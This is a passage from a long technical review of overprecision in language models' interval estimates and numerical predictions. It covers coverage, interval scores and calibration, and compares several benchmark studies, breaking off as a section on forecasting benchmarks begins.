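# Overprecision in Language Models' Interval Estimates and Numerical Predictions

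## What overprecision means and how it is measured

Overprecision is unwarranted certainty that an estimate is accurate. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and researchers now look for it in large language models. The usual sign is ranges that are too narrow. For example, a model gives ranges for many quantities and assigns each range a 90% probability of containing the true value, but far fewer than 90% of them do.

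One question in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks language models to predict the 2025 silver deficit, the amount by which demand would exceed supply, in millions of ounces. Suppose a model answers 175, with a 90% interval from 150 to 200. The 175 is a point estimate, a single number. The interval adds a claim about how far off that number might be: there is a 90% chance that the deficit lies between 150 and 200. The actual deficit was 117.6, so this interval would have missed it.

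One miss proves little, because a sound 90% interval misses one time in ten. Overprecision shows only over many questions.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated overprecision from two other errors that researchers had also called overconfidence. Overestimation is believing that one's performance was better than it was, as when a student thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one did better than others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat it.

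The silver answer involves neither overestimation nor overplacement. The model would overestimate if it predicted that eight of its ten forecasts would land close to the truth and only five did. It would overplace if it ranked its forecast above those of market analysts who came closer. Its interval can be too narrow without either error, and overprecision can even occur with underestimation. For example, a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she actually passed is too sure of a score that is too low.

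Much of the work on language models blurs this distinction because it asks how likely an answer is to be right, on questions with right and wrong answers. Moore and Healy objected to that design in research on people. If someone is too sure of their answer when asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, they are overrating both their performance and the precision of their knowledge, and no analysis can separate the two. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models and found average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. They acknowledge that their figures mix overestimation with overprecision. Interval questions separate the two better, since a range for the silver deficit can be too narrow whether the estimate at its centre is too high or too low.

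### Coverage, width and calibration

An interval has a lower bound l, an upper bound u and a width of u − l. Its stated level, conventionally written 1 − α, is the probability with which it is supposed to contain the true value y, so a 90% interval has α = 0.10. Coverage, or the hit rate, is the share of intervals in a set for which l ≤ y ≤ u. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a set of 90% intervals is calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. Overprecision is coverage well below the stated level. If coverage is well above that level, the intervals are too wide.

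How far a hit rate must fall below 90% to indicate overprecision depends on the number of questions. On 100 independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would usually contain the true answer between 84% and 96% of the time. On 1,000 questions, the size of Qin and Andriushchenko's test, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

Researchers often ask for intervals at several confidence levels and plot coverage against the stated level, so that calibrated answers fall on the diagonal. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident* with Fermi questions, which are rough estimation problems such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The model answers to the nearest power of ten. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coverage barely changed with the stated level. Its intervals contained 63% of the true values at a stated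 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Researchers can also fix the range and ask for the probability. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and a minimum age, asked for a best guess at the age of death, and then asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They could get the real probability from American life tables, without data on individual deaths. For the one-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%. The same models therefore looked overconfident at one range and underconfident at another. An interval question at a fixed 90% tests only one confidence level, so its result may not hold for other ways of asking.

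None of these measures requires a view on whether a model has beliefs. They compare the numbers in its answers with the facts.

### What kind of interval

The percentage attached to an interval means different things for different kinds of interval. A confidence interval, in the strict sense, expresses sampling error. If 52% of 1,000 people in a poll favour a proposal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%. If pollsters repeated the survey many times and calculated the range the same way each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share, provided that every assumption behind the calculation holds, a condition that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses. The range doesn't account for people who refused to answer, a leading question or opinions that change next week. It also doesn't give the probability that this particular range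 contains the true share. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory, describing the procedure as "devoid of any 'belief'" about the value.

Given the data and a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before seeing the data, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the value. A prediction interval is for a future observation, so it must also allow for the randomness of that observation. After thousands of rolls of a die, one can estimate that its average is very close to 3.5, but a sensible prediction interval for the next roll still runs from 1 to 6.

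Tests of language models ask for intervals meant to express all of the uncertainty in the answer, whatever the prompt calls them. A model estimating the number of pennies in Pennsylvania has no sample from which to compute a textbook confidence interval. Epstein and colleagues ask for a "confidence interval" in their prompt but explain in an appendix that they mean a credible interval. Qin and Andriushchenko ask for a "prediction interval", with a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The label could affect the result. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists the confusion of confidence intervals with probability statements among the most common misreadings, and a model that took "confidence interval" in its textbook sense might allow only for sampling error and give too narrow an interval. Neither team compared the two wordings, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

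A calibrated interval has to cover all of the uncertainty, both chance variation and the answerer's limited knowledge. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked people how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. Commute times vary from worker to worker, and people have only a rough idea of their distribution, including where its middle lies. A calibrated interval for this question must therefore be wider than the real spread of commutes. The people in these experiments got the spread roughly right but left out most of the allowance for their own ignorance.

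That omission makes intervals too narrow. Suppose that commutes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that guesses about its centre are typically off by as much as individual commutes differ from it. An interval as wide as the middle 90% of real commutes would then contain a random worker's commute only about 76% of the time. It would have to be 1.4 times as wide to reach 90%.

### The interval score

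Coverage alone is easy to game. A model that answered every question with "minus infinity to plus infinity" would reach 100% coverage, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out. A forecaster who wanted exactly 90% could give extremely wide ranges for nine questions out of ten and a deliberately wrong range for the tenth. The forecaster would look perfectly calibrated, but the ranges would provide no useful information.

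The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972 and which many papers call the Winkler score, adds a charge for width:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer bound, if the value lies outside)

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level 2/α is 20, so each unit by which an interval misses adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. If the true silver deficit is 120, the interval 150–200 misses by 30 and scores 50 + 20 × 30 = 650, where 50 is its width. The interval 90–210 contains the true value, so its score is its width, 120. If the deficit were 160, both intervals would contain it and the narrower one would score better, with 50 against 120.

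The multiplier 2/α follows from the score's purpose, which is to reward honest reporting. Raising the lower bound by one unit reduces the width by one unit on every question, but adds 2/α units of penalty whenever the true value lies below the bound. These effects balance on average when the probability of a value below the bound is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same reasoning applies to the upper bound. For a 90% interval, forecasters therefore minimize their expected score by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of their own distribution. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reporting is the best strategy.

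If the score were computed in raw units, questions about national populations would outweigh questions about interest rates. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore apply it to logarithms, so that only ratios matter, though this limits the method to positive quantities. With natural logarithms, the interval 150–200 scores 4.75 and 90–210 scores 0.85. Epstein and colleagues score the exponent of ten instead, so their scores are on a different scale. Scores at different stated confidence levels are not comparable either. GPT-4o-mini's average score on the Fermi questions rose from 27.92 at 90% to 55.58 at 95% and 237.57 at 99%, largely because the penalty for a miss rose from 20 to 40 to 200 while coverage hardly changed.

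### A common yardstick

Studies report coverage at different stated levels, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, it isn't obvious whether 60% coverage from 95% intervals is worse than 50% coverage from 90% intervals. One way to compare them is to estimate how many times wider the intervals would have to be to reach their stated coverage.

If errors are normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation σ on every question, an interval centred on the point estimate contains the true value 90% of the time when it extends 1.645σ each way, and 50% of the time when it extends 0.674σ each way. Stated 90% intervals that contain the true value only 50% of the time would therefore have to be 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4, times as wide to reach 90% coverage. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

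| Coverage found | Widening needed, stated level 90% | Stated level 95% | Stated level 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

So 60% coverage from 95% intervals is about as bad as 50% coverage from 90% intervals. The table also shows why a ten-point drop matters more when coverage is low than when it is high.

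The conversion fails when estimates are biased. Suppose that a model's estimates run too high by one standard deviation and that its 90% intervals cover 50%. Reaching 90% coverage by widening alone would require intervals 2.2 times as wide. But moving every interval down by the amount of the bias would raise coverage from 50% to 71% without any widening, so both 2.2 and the conversion's 2.4 overstate how much too narrow the intervals are.

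Heavy tails make the factors in the table too small. If very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, the intervals have to widen much more to catch the last few cases. Going from 50% to 90% coverage takes a factor of 3.3 under a Laplace distribution, which has moderately heavy tails, and 6.3 under a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are extremely heavy. Heavy tails are likely in practice. If a model's interval widths do not track difficulty, its errors will be tiny relative to its intervals on easy questions and enormous on hard ones, and the mixture has heavy tails even if the errors on each kind of question are normal. The factors are useful for comparing studies, but methods that use the model's actual past errors, such as conformal prediction, are better for repairing its intervals.

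On the Fermi questions, the conversion gives GPT-4o-mini a factor of 1.8 for its 90% intervals, 2.4 for its 95% intervals and 2.8 for its 99% intervals. If the intervals had come from a normal distribution that was only too narrow, the factor would have been the same at every level. Coverage would then have risen from 63% at the 90% level to about 71% at 95% and 84% at 99%, but it stayed near 60%. The figures are rough because these answers vary by whole powers of ten, but no single factor describes this model's overprecision.

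### A bad centre or a narrow width

An interval can miss the true value because its centre is too far off or because it is too narrow. The silver interval of 150–200 would have contained 120 if it had been widened to 115–235 around the same centre, or if it had kept its width and been centred anywhere from 95 to 145. Both faults count against the stated level, because a 90% interval should be wide enough to allow for error in its centre. A forecaster who knows very little can still be calibrated by giving very wide ranges.

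If a new model has higher coverage than its predecessor, its intervals may have widened to match its errors, or its errors may have shrunk while its intervals stayed the same. Neither coverage nor the interval score distinguishes between these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor score. Qin and Andriushchenko interpret this as a case of wide intervals that still miss, which may be right, but a few narrow intervals that missed by orders of magnitude would produce the same coverage and score.

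Widths and errors are worth examining separately. If 90% intervals are calibrated and errors are normally distributed, the average absolute error is about half the distance from the centre to either bound, and misses fall equally often on both sides. Misses that nearly all fall on one side are a sign of a biased centre.

### The stages of training

The reason a model's intervals are too narrow may depend on how its developers trained it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. The penalty in pretraining depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the model does better by spreading probability over several continuations when the text is hard to predict. Its written intervals may still be too narrow, because the text includes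 the too-narrow ranges that people write. Everything after pretraining is post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. In preference training, human raters choose between answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and they then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Post-training can also include tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. Michael and colleagues suggest preference training as a possible source of overconfidence. They reason that if people like assured answers, the model learns to sound assured. All eleven of their models had already gone through post-training, so we cannot tell from their results at which stage the excess confidence arose. Finding out would require comparing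 the same model before and after each stage.

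## Tests on quantities whose values are known

The most direct way to test for overprecision is to ask the model about numbers that someone has already measured or calculated. The main risk is that the answer appeared in the model's training text, in which case a narrow interval is justified and the test measures memory more than judgment.

Four studies handled this risk differently. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions with numerical answers, many of which a model could already know. Epstein and colleagues used Fermi questions, which call for a rough calculation. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) and *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) calculated new statistics from large datasets, such as the average salary in a narrow group of jobs, so that the answers were unlikely to be in print. All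 four studies found overprecision, ranging from slight to enormous, and much of that variation comes from the questions and the prompts.

### Intervals that ignore the stated level

Bahaj and colleagues set the confidence level in the prompt. They told two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, to give a lower and an upper bound and to be 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% sure that the answer lay between them. They also told the models to set the bounds further apart when less sure and, in one variant of the prompt, to reason step by step.

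Of the questions, 3,262 came from FinQA, a dataset about companies' financial reports; 2,058 from medical exams; and 1,606 from MMLU, a broad test of general and academic knowledge. The team kept only questions whose answer was a bare number and removed the options from multiple-choice questions. One question was how many doses of the oral typhoid vaccine Ty21a doctors recommend (three). The hit rates, in percent, were as follows.

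| Questions | Model | Stated level 60% | Stated level 80% | Stated level 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Financial | GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| General knowledge | GPT-3.5-turbo | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| General knowledge, with step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 81 | 80 |

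The hit rate hardly changes with the stated confidence level. For GPT-4o-mini's medical intervals, it therefore matches the stated level at 60% but is 35 points too low at 95%. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's general-knowledge intervals are too wide at 60% and too narrow at 95%. Testing only 60% intervals on these two sets of questions would have shown no overprecision in GPT-4o-mini.

A hit rate can stay flat even when the intervals widen. On exam questions, a model often either knows the exact answer or has it badly wrong, so moderate widening turns few misses into hits. Bahaj and colleagues address this by reporting the correlation between an interval's width and its stated confidence level, which was within about 0.01 of zero in every setting. This correlation provides little information because the general-knowledge answers range from −128 to nearly 10 trillion, and a handful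 of huge intervals dominates the calculation. Even if every interval had been proportional to its answer and had widened exactly as a normal distribution requires, the correlation would have been at most about 0.014.

Better evidence comes from an appendix in which the team divides each interval's width by its larger bound, so that large and small answers count equally. In each setting, the highest and lowest averages across confidence levels and repeated runs differ by less than half. With calibrated intervals, this measure would have roughly doubled between the 60% and 95% levels, so the two models did largely ignore the level.

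By the same measure, their intervals were wider on harder material. GPT-3.5-turbo's intervals averaged about a third of the larger bound on general knowledge and just under half on the financial questions. Widening them was the right adjustment but much too small, since the model's hit rate still fell from 59% to 6%.

GPT-3.5-turbo's 6% hit rate on the financial questions seems to reflect missing information. FinQA's questions require figures from a particular company's report, but the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues describe contains only instructions, an explanation of the confidence level, a format and the question. Without the report, a question about the change in revenue between two years may not even identify the company. A further experiment supports this reading. When the team added a hint containing a random interval generated near the right answer, the hit rate rose to between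 36% and 38% on the financial questions but stayed just below 60% on general knowledge. A calibrated model would have given extremely wide intervals without the report, so the financial results do show overprecision, but they are almost no evidence of how well these models judge financial quantities.

The prompt may also contain an error. The appendix gives the chance that the answer is below the lower bound as 100 − c/2 percent, where c is the stated level. For a 90% interval, that formula gives 55% instead of the correct 5%. The error is harmless if it is only in the paper. If the models received the same formula, every prompt contradicted itself, although each one then stated the level in plain words.

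Epstein and colleagues found that coverage also stayed roughly constant across higher confidence levels, from 90% to 99.8%. They tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of xAI's Grok) on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. For each question, they asked for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the interval from 10^L to 10^U was a confidence interval at 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. The models could reason briefly, but the whole reply was limited to 256 tokens (words or word fragments). On average, the 99% intervals contained the true value about 65% of the time. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

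One weakness is the answer key, which gives 10^13 as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny's is about 2.85 square centimetres, so the correct number is about 4 × 10^14. A model that worked this out and answered with the interval from 10^14 to 10^15 would have been marked wrong. This is one of only four sample questions in the paper, and nobody has published a count of the errors in the other answers. Wrong answers in the key reduce coverage at every confidence level and would help to flatten the curve.

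They cannot explain all of the shortfall. Epstein and colleagues also estimated GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to different exponents as the first token of its answer. Intervals built this way contained the key's answer 85% of the time at a stated confidence of 90%, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. So at least nine-tenths of the key's answers lay within a range to which the model assigned some probability, but the intervals it wrote out missed many of them.

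### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which they call a perception tunnel, for the plateau. They suggest that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer but uses only part of it in each reply.

Suppose the slice holds 65% of the distribution. In one reply it might run from the 10th to the 75th percentile. The model treats this slice as the whole distribution. Asked for a 90% interval, it leaves out 5% of the slice at each end and reports the values at about the 13th and 72nd percentiles of the full distribution. The interval therefore contains only 58.5% of the full distribution. In another reply the slice might start at the 30th percentile, and the interval would be higher but would still contain 58.5% of the distribution.

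If the slice holds a share β of the distribution and the stated level is 1 − α, each interval contains β(1 − α) of the distribution. The slice starts at a uniformly random position, and β is constant for a given model and question. One line in the paper's appendix gives (1 − α)/β instead, which must be an error because it can exceed 1.

This explains the plateau, because coverage cannot exceed β however high the stated level. With β at 0.65, the formula gives coverage of 58.5% for 90% intervals, 62% for 95% and 64% for 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, about as close as one could expect with 500 questions.

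But the formula also implies that coverage should fall in proportion to the stated level. If 95% intervals contain the true value 60% of the time, 60% intervals should contain it only 38% of the time. Epstein and colleagues only asked for levels of 90% or higher, and in that range the formula predicts nearly constant coverage. Bahaj and colleagues asked the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for both 60% and 95% intervals, and on medical questions coverage was 60% at both levels. On general knowledge questions with step-by-step reasoning, its 60% intervals had 81% coverage, which could not happen if they were slices of a correct distribution, because such slices never produce coverage above the stated level. These results don't strictly refute the formula, since exam questions differ from Fermi problems. But a simpler explanation that fits both studies is that the model writes an interval of a habitual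 width, whatever level the prompt requests.

The hypothesis also predicts that if one asks the same question many times, the slice should move and the two bounds should rise and fall together, which would be easy to check. With β at 0.65 and a 90% level, the lower bounds would be spread evenly between about the 3rd and the 38th percentiles of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of these lower bounds would fall at the 5th percentile of the full distribution, where the lower bound of a correct 90% interval belongs. Likewise, the 95th percentile of the upper bounds would give the correct upper bound. One could therefore recover the correct interval from repeated answers without knowing β. Epstein and colleagues prove this result but report no experiment that tests it.

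All of this assumes that the full distribution is right. The token probabilities give that assumption some support, since they gave much higher coverage than the written intervals. There is also evidence that models' internal activations contain information about the spread of their answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a probe (a small model that reads these activations) predicted how widely a language model's numerical answers would scatter over repeated samples. The probe's 50%, 90% and 95% intervals contained close to those shares of the samples.

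A model's answers can differ from each other much less than they differ from the true value, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to predict regression coefficients, which express how much an outcome changes with each feature in a dataset. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and the two models. Averaging 20 of Gemini's answers was no more accurate than using one. Even an interval that covered the whole distribution of such answers would be too narrow.

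Epstein and colleagues also suggest that a model's written reasoning commits it to one line of thought and so makes its final answer too certain. They define an index of how much the reasoning reduces the spread of possible answers, but they don't measure it. A reduction would show overprecision only if certainty grew faster than accuracy, because good reasoning should also make an answer more certain.

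### Population statistics and reasoning effort

Hobor and colleagues tested this indirectly by varying how much a model reasons before it answers. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets: a personality survey, the American health survey NHANES, national health statistics from the research network NCD-RisC, and job listings from the website Glassdoor. One question asks what percentage of Germans score extremely high on conscientiousness. The team calculated the answers, which are statistics for subgroups, from the raw data.

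Nine of the eleven models could reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The team ran these nine at low, medium and high effort where the settings allowed it. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, served as controls. Each model had to give an estimate and a 95% interval.

Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across all combinations of model and reasoning effort. It was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2, and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models tested. Pooled across models, coverage did not differ significantly with effort, even though intervals became wider relative to the estimates at higher effort. This widening is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning narrowed a model's view. The two controls were about as overprecise as the rest.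 A few models became more accurate with more reasoning. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, then changed little.

Some models gave no usable answer to many questions, which makes it harder to compare effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its 2,000-token allowance on reasoning and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, against 24% at high effort, when it answered everything. The questions it answered at low effort were probably easier. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, mostly because it declined or asked for clarification. Declining can be reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, but it earns no credit in the coverage score.

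Many misses came from bad estimates. On the health survey's percentage questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. They tended to underestimate how common conditions and habits were.

The lowest coverage figures may also be partly an artefact. Claude Haiku 4.5's median error was about 90% of the true value and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 80% and 89%, compared with 39% for the older GPT-4.1. Ignorance alone seems unlikely to put half of Sonnet's estimates that far off. Confusion over units could explain such large errors, since a model that wrote 0.2 for 20% would be off by 99%. Hobor and colleagues report no check for this. The problem is less likely to affect the results for the most accurate models, whose 95% intervals still missed more than half of the true values.

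### Whole distributions and five real samples

Renda and colleagues asked language models to describe their uncertainty about 178 quantities as probability distributions, not just intervals. The quantities were mostly averages for subgroups: 74 from NHANES, 61 from the investment database PitchBook and 43 from Glassdoor. One is the average funding raised by companies outside the United States that are not in technology and have more than ten people. The models usually gave the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, but for proportions they gave the two parameters of a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4, o3-mini and o4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They excluded a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it kept confusing units.

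The accuracy test compared each model's estimate with one calculated from a tiny sample of real data. For example, a statistician with no prior knowledge could estimate the average weight of American adults with diabetes by drawing five such people from the survey and averaging their weights. If weights in this group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, that estimate has a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 kg. The model passes if its estimate is closer to the true average than the five-person estimate is.

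OpenAI's o4-mini beat estimates from five samples on 70% of the health quantities, 60% of the investment quantities and 39% of the salaries. It beat estimates from 30 samples on 36%, 38% and 9%. But most models had an average error no smaller than that of the five-sample estimates, and some had a much larger one. A model that is usually more accurate but has no smaller average error must sometimes make large errors, and its stated uncertainty should allow for them.

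Five samples are easier to beat in the investment data than in the salary data. Five salaries for similar jobs give a fairly good idea of the average, but five companies' funding totals give a poor one, because a single very large total can raise the average of the whole group. Updating o4-mini's distribution with five real samples gave a better result than using the same five samples alone in 72% to 77% of cases.

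To test calibration, Renda and colleagues divided each distribution into four parts with equal probability. The true value should fall into each part a quarter of the time. If both outer parts contain too many true values, the distributions are too narrow, and if only the lowest part contains too many, the estimates are too high. All of the models overestimated in all three domains. In the investment data, true values fell too often into both outer parts, so those distributions were also clearly too narrow.

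The distance between the true values and the models' means gives a rough measure of overprecision. Under a calibrated normal distribution, 80% of true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models in each domain, more than 80% lay within two standard deviations on salaries and health, but reaching 80% on investments took three standard deviations. To be calibrated at the 80% level, these models' distributions would need to be at most 1.6 times as wide on salaries and health and about 2.3 times as wide on investments. A model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to which of its estimates were less accurate in the health data, but not consistently in the other two domains.

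The team then varied the settings and prompts for o4-mini and GPT-4o. Temperature (which controls the randomness of the output), reasoning effort and the general instructions to the model made almost no difference. The form of the question affected calibration somewhat, but not accuracy. One version asked directly for the parameters of the distribution, another for five percentiles, and another for a best guess followed by a standard deviation. Asking for the parameters gave the best calibration for o4-mini, while asking for percentiles worked best for GPT-4o. For each model, the best-calibrated version also produced the widest distributions, so the improvement may not reflect better judgment about which questions were hard.

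Three features of the design limit the conclusions. Funding totals are never negative and are highly unequal, so a symmetrical bell curve fits them poorly, and requiring one may have caused some of the apparent overprecision on investments. The direct prompt contains a worked example with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, which may have nudged the models towards similar proportions. The quantities within a domain are also not independent. A model that overestimates American salaries in general will be too high on most of the 43 salary questions, so these questions provide less evidence than 43 independent ones would.

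### Sampling error mistaken for total uncertainty

Hobor and colleagues wanted intervals with a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the sample question in their paper asks for a "95% confidence interval" on a survey percentage. If the models interpreted that phrase in its textbook sense and allowed only for sampling error, their low coverage would partly result from the question's wording.

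The numbers fit this objection surprisingly well. If 20% of a group has some characteristic, a survey of 500 people, around the minimum group size in this study, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 percentage points. With 5,000 people, it is ±1.1 points. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was 23% of the true value, which would be 4.6 points in this example. If its errors were normally distributed, intervals of ±3.5 points would contain the true value 39% of the time, and intervals of ±1.1 points 13% of the time. Hobor and colleagues found coverage between 9% and 44%. This match doesn't prove the objection, because models could produce intervals of the same width for other reasons.

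*Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o descriptions of 2,096 pairs of variables from real datasets and asked it to predict each pair's correlation as a mean and a standard deviation. In 74% of cases, the standard deviation it gave was exactly 0.1, which is roughly the sampling error of a weak correlation in a sample of 100. They conclude that the model was reporting sampling variability for a hypothetical sample of that size instead of its own uncertainty. The 95% intervals computed from its predictions contained the true correlation 49.1% of the time.

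Confusion about standard deviations explains only part of the problem in this test. Gong and Castro Fernandez also asked GPT-4o for a single number and built distributions from the probabilities it gave to different correlations. That prompt did not involve a standard deviation, so this confusion could not have affected the result. With a standard smoothing rule, the 95% intervals still had only 59.9% coverage, although a rule that smooths too little would also lower coverage.

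In the other tests, models were overprecise even though the question lacked the suspect wording or involved no sample to which that wording could apply. Bahaj and colleagues explained that the model should be 95% sure the answer lies between the bounds, but coverage at that level never exceeded 80% unless the prompt included a hint near the right answer. A Fermi question about pennies is not based on a survey. Renda and colleagues told the models at length that the standard deviation should express uncertainty about the population average, but the distributions for investments were still much too narrow. In Hobor and colleagues' own study, every model received the same kind of question, yet coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times that for Claude Haiku 4.5.

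Models may not take the phrase in its technical sense. People commonly misread it as a probability statement, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also notes, and a model that had learned this misreading would understand the question as Hobor and colleagues meant it. Even then, it might copy the widths that usually accompany percentages in survey reports, which reflect sampling error however the reader interprets them.

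The two studies that used NHANES and Glassdoor suggest that prompt wording may affect how often models' intervals contain the true value. Renda and colleagues used a long prompt about what kind of uncertainty to express, and the best of an older set of models had more than 80% of true values within two standard deviations, which is about a 95% interval. Hobor and colleagues used a short request for a confidence interval, and newer models never exceeded 44%. But the studies differed in other ways too, including that Renda and colleagues asked mostly about averages and Hobor and colleagues often about percentages. Putting the same questions to the same models in both wordings would isolate the effect of the prompt. Another test would be to state the size of the survey in the prompt and vary it. If a model's interval shrank as the survey grew, while its estimate got no more accurate, the model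 would be reporting sampling error instead of its own uncertainty. Neither team ran these tests. Present evidence indicates that at least one model confuses the two, which probably lowered the figures in Hobor and colleagues by an unknown amount.

### Why the results do not form a ranking

The table below shows how much wider intervals with a given coverage would need to be to reach their stated level, assuming normal errors centred on the true value.

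| Study | Quantities | Model | Stated level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahaj and colleagues | General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Bahaj and colleagues | Medical exams | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Bahaj and colleagues | Company finances | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 21% | 7.3 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 59% | 2.4 |
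| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | Average of three | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Gong and Castro Fernandez | Correlations | GPT-4o | 95% | 49% | 3.0 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% | 3.5 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20% | 7.7 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 16 |

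The table can't show whether GPT-5.2 is more overprecise than GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, because the two answered different questions and were given different prompts. GPT-5.2 looks far worse in the table, but results can vary widely between question sets even for a single model. In the four rows for GPT-4o-mini at the 95% level, the model needs intervals twice as wide on one set of questions and seven times as wide on another, where it probably lacked the documents it needed.

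The largest factors are the least reliable. When coverage is near 10%, the calculation extrapolates from the few estimates closest to the truth, and a consistent bias or a mix-up of units inflates the result. A moderate factor can hide intervals that do not respond to the confidence level requested in the prompt. For example, GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge intervals with step-by-step reasoning would have to be 1.5 times as wide at the 95% level but only about 0.6 times as wide at the 60% level.

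Comparisons within a study, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are safer, although the models in that study didn't all answer the same share of the questions. Results also vary greatly from one set of quantities to the next. Zou and Liu used the same prompt on six benchmarks and found that the coverage of the models' stated uncertainty ranged from 10% to 100%.

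## Forecasts of quantities not yet known

So far, coverage is higher in the main test of interval forecasts than in most tests on known quantities. One might have expected models to be more overprecise about the future than about existing facts. No training text contains next month's inflation rate, for example, so memory cannot justify a narrow interval, and even someone who knew everything about today's economy would not know the rate exactly.

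Forecasting questions rule out memorized answers only if the outcome is still unknown when the model answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate sixteen American economic indicators every hour until each official release. When a model kept estimating for five days after the release, its estimates jumped to the published figure. Over six months, the best model, GPT-5, matched the consensus of professional economists on the study's main score. But the models gave single numbers, so the study does not measure overprecision.

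### Coverage in QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. All the models had documented knowledge cutoffs before September 2025. A program had generated the questions from news articles. About a quarter concerned business, finance and technology, and the rest covered topics such as politics, sports and crime.

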